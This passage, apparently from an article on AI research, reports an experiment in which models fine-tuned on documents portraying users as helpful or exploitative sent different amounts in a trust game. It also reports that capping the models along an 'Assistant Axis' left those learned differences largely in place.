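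When the partner was an AI user with a record of ten fair exchanges, the model trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the one trained on exploitative users sent $3.70. Kumar and colleagues also capped the models along the Assistant Axis to check whether the training had merely moved them away from the default assistant. The differences in trust and beliefs about users largely remained.

The documents changed what the models believed about people, so the smaller payments may reflect expectations more than preferences. But the result suggests that a cap leaves changes made by fine-tuning in place, whether or not the developer wanted them. The experiment used the cap to rule out persona drift, so it doesn't show whether a cap would preserve an edit when a prompt asks the model to play the cynic.
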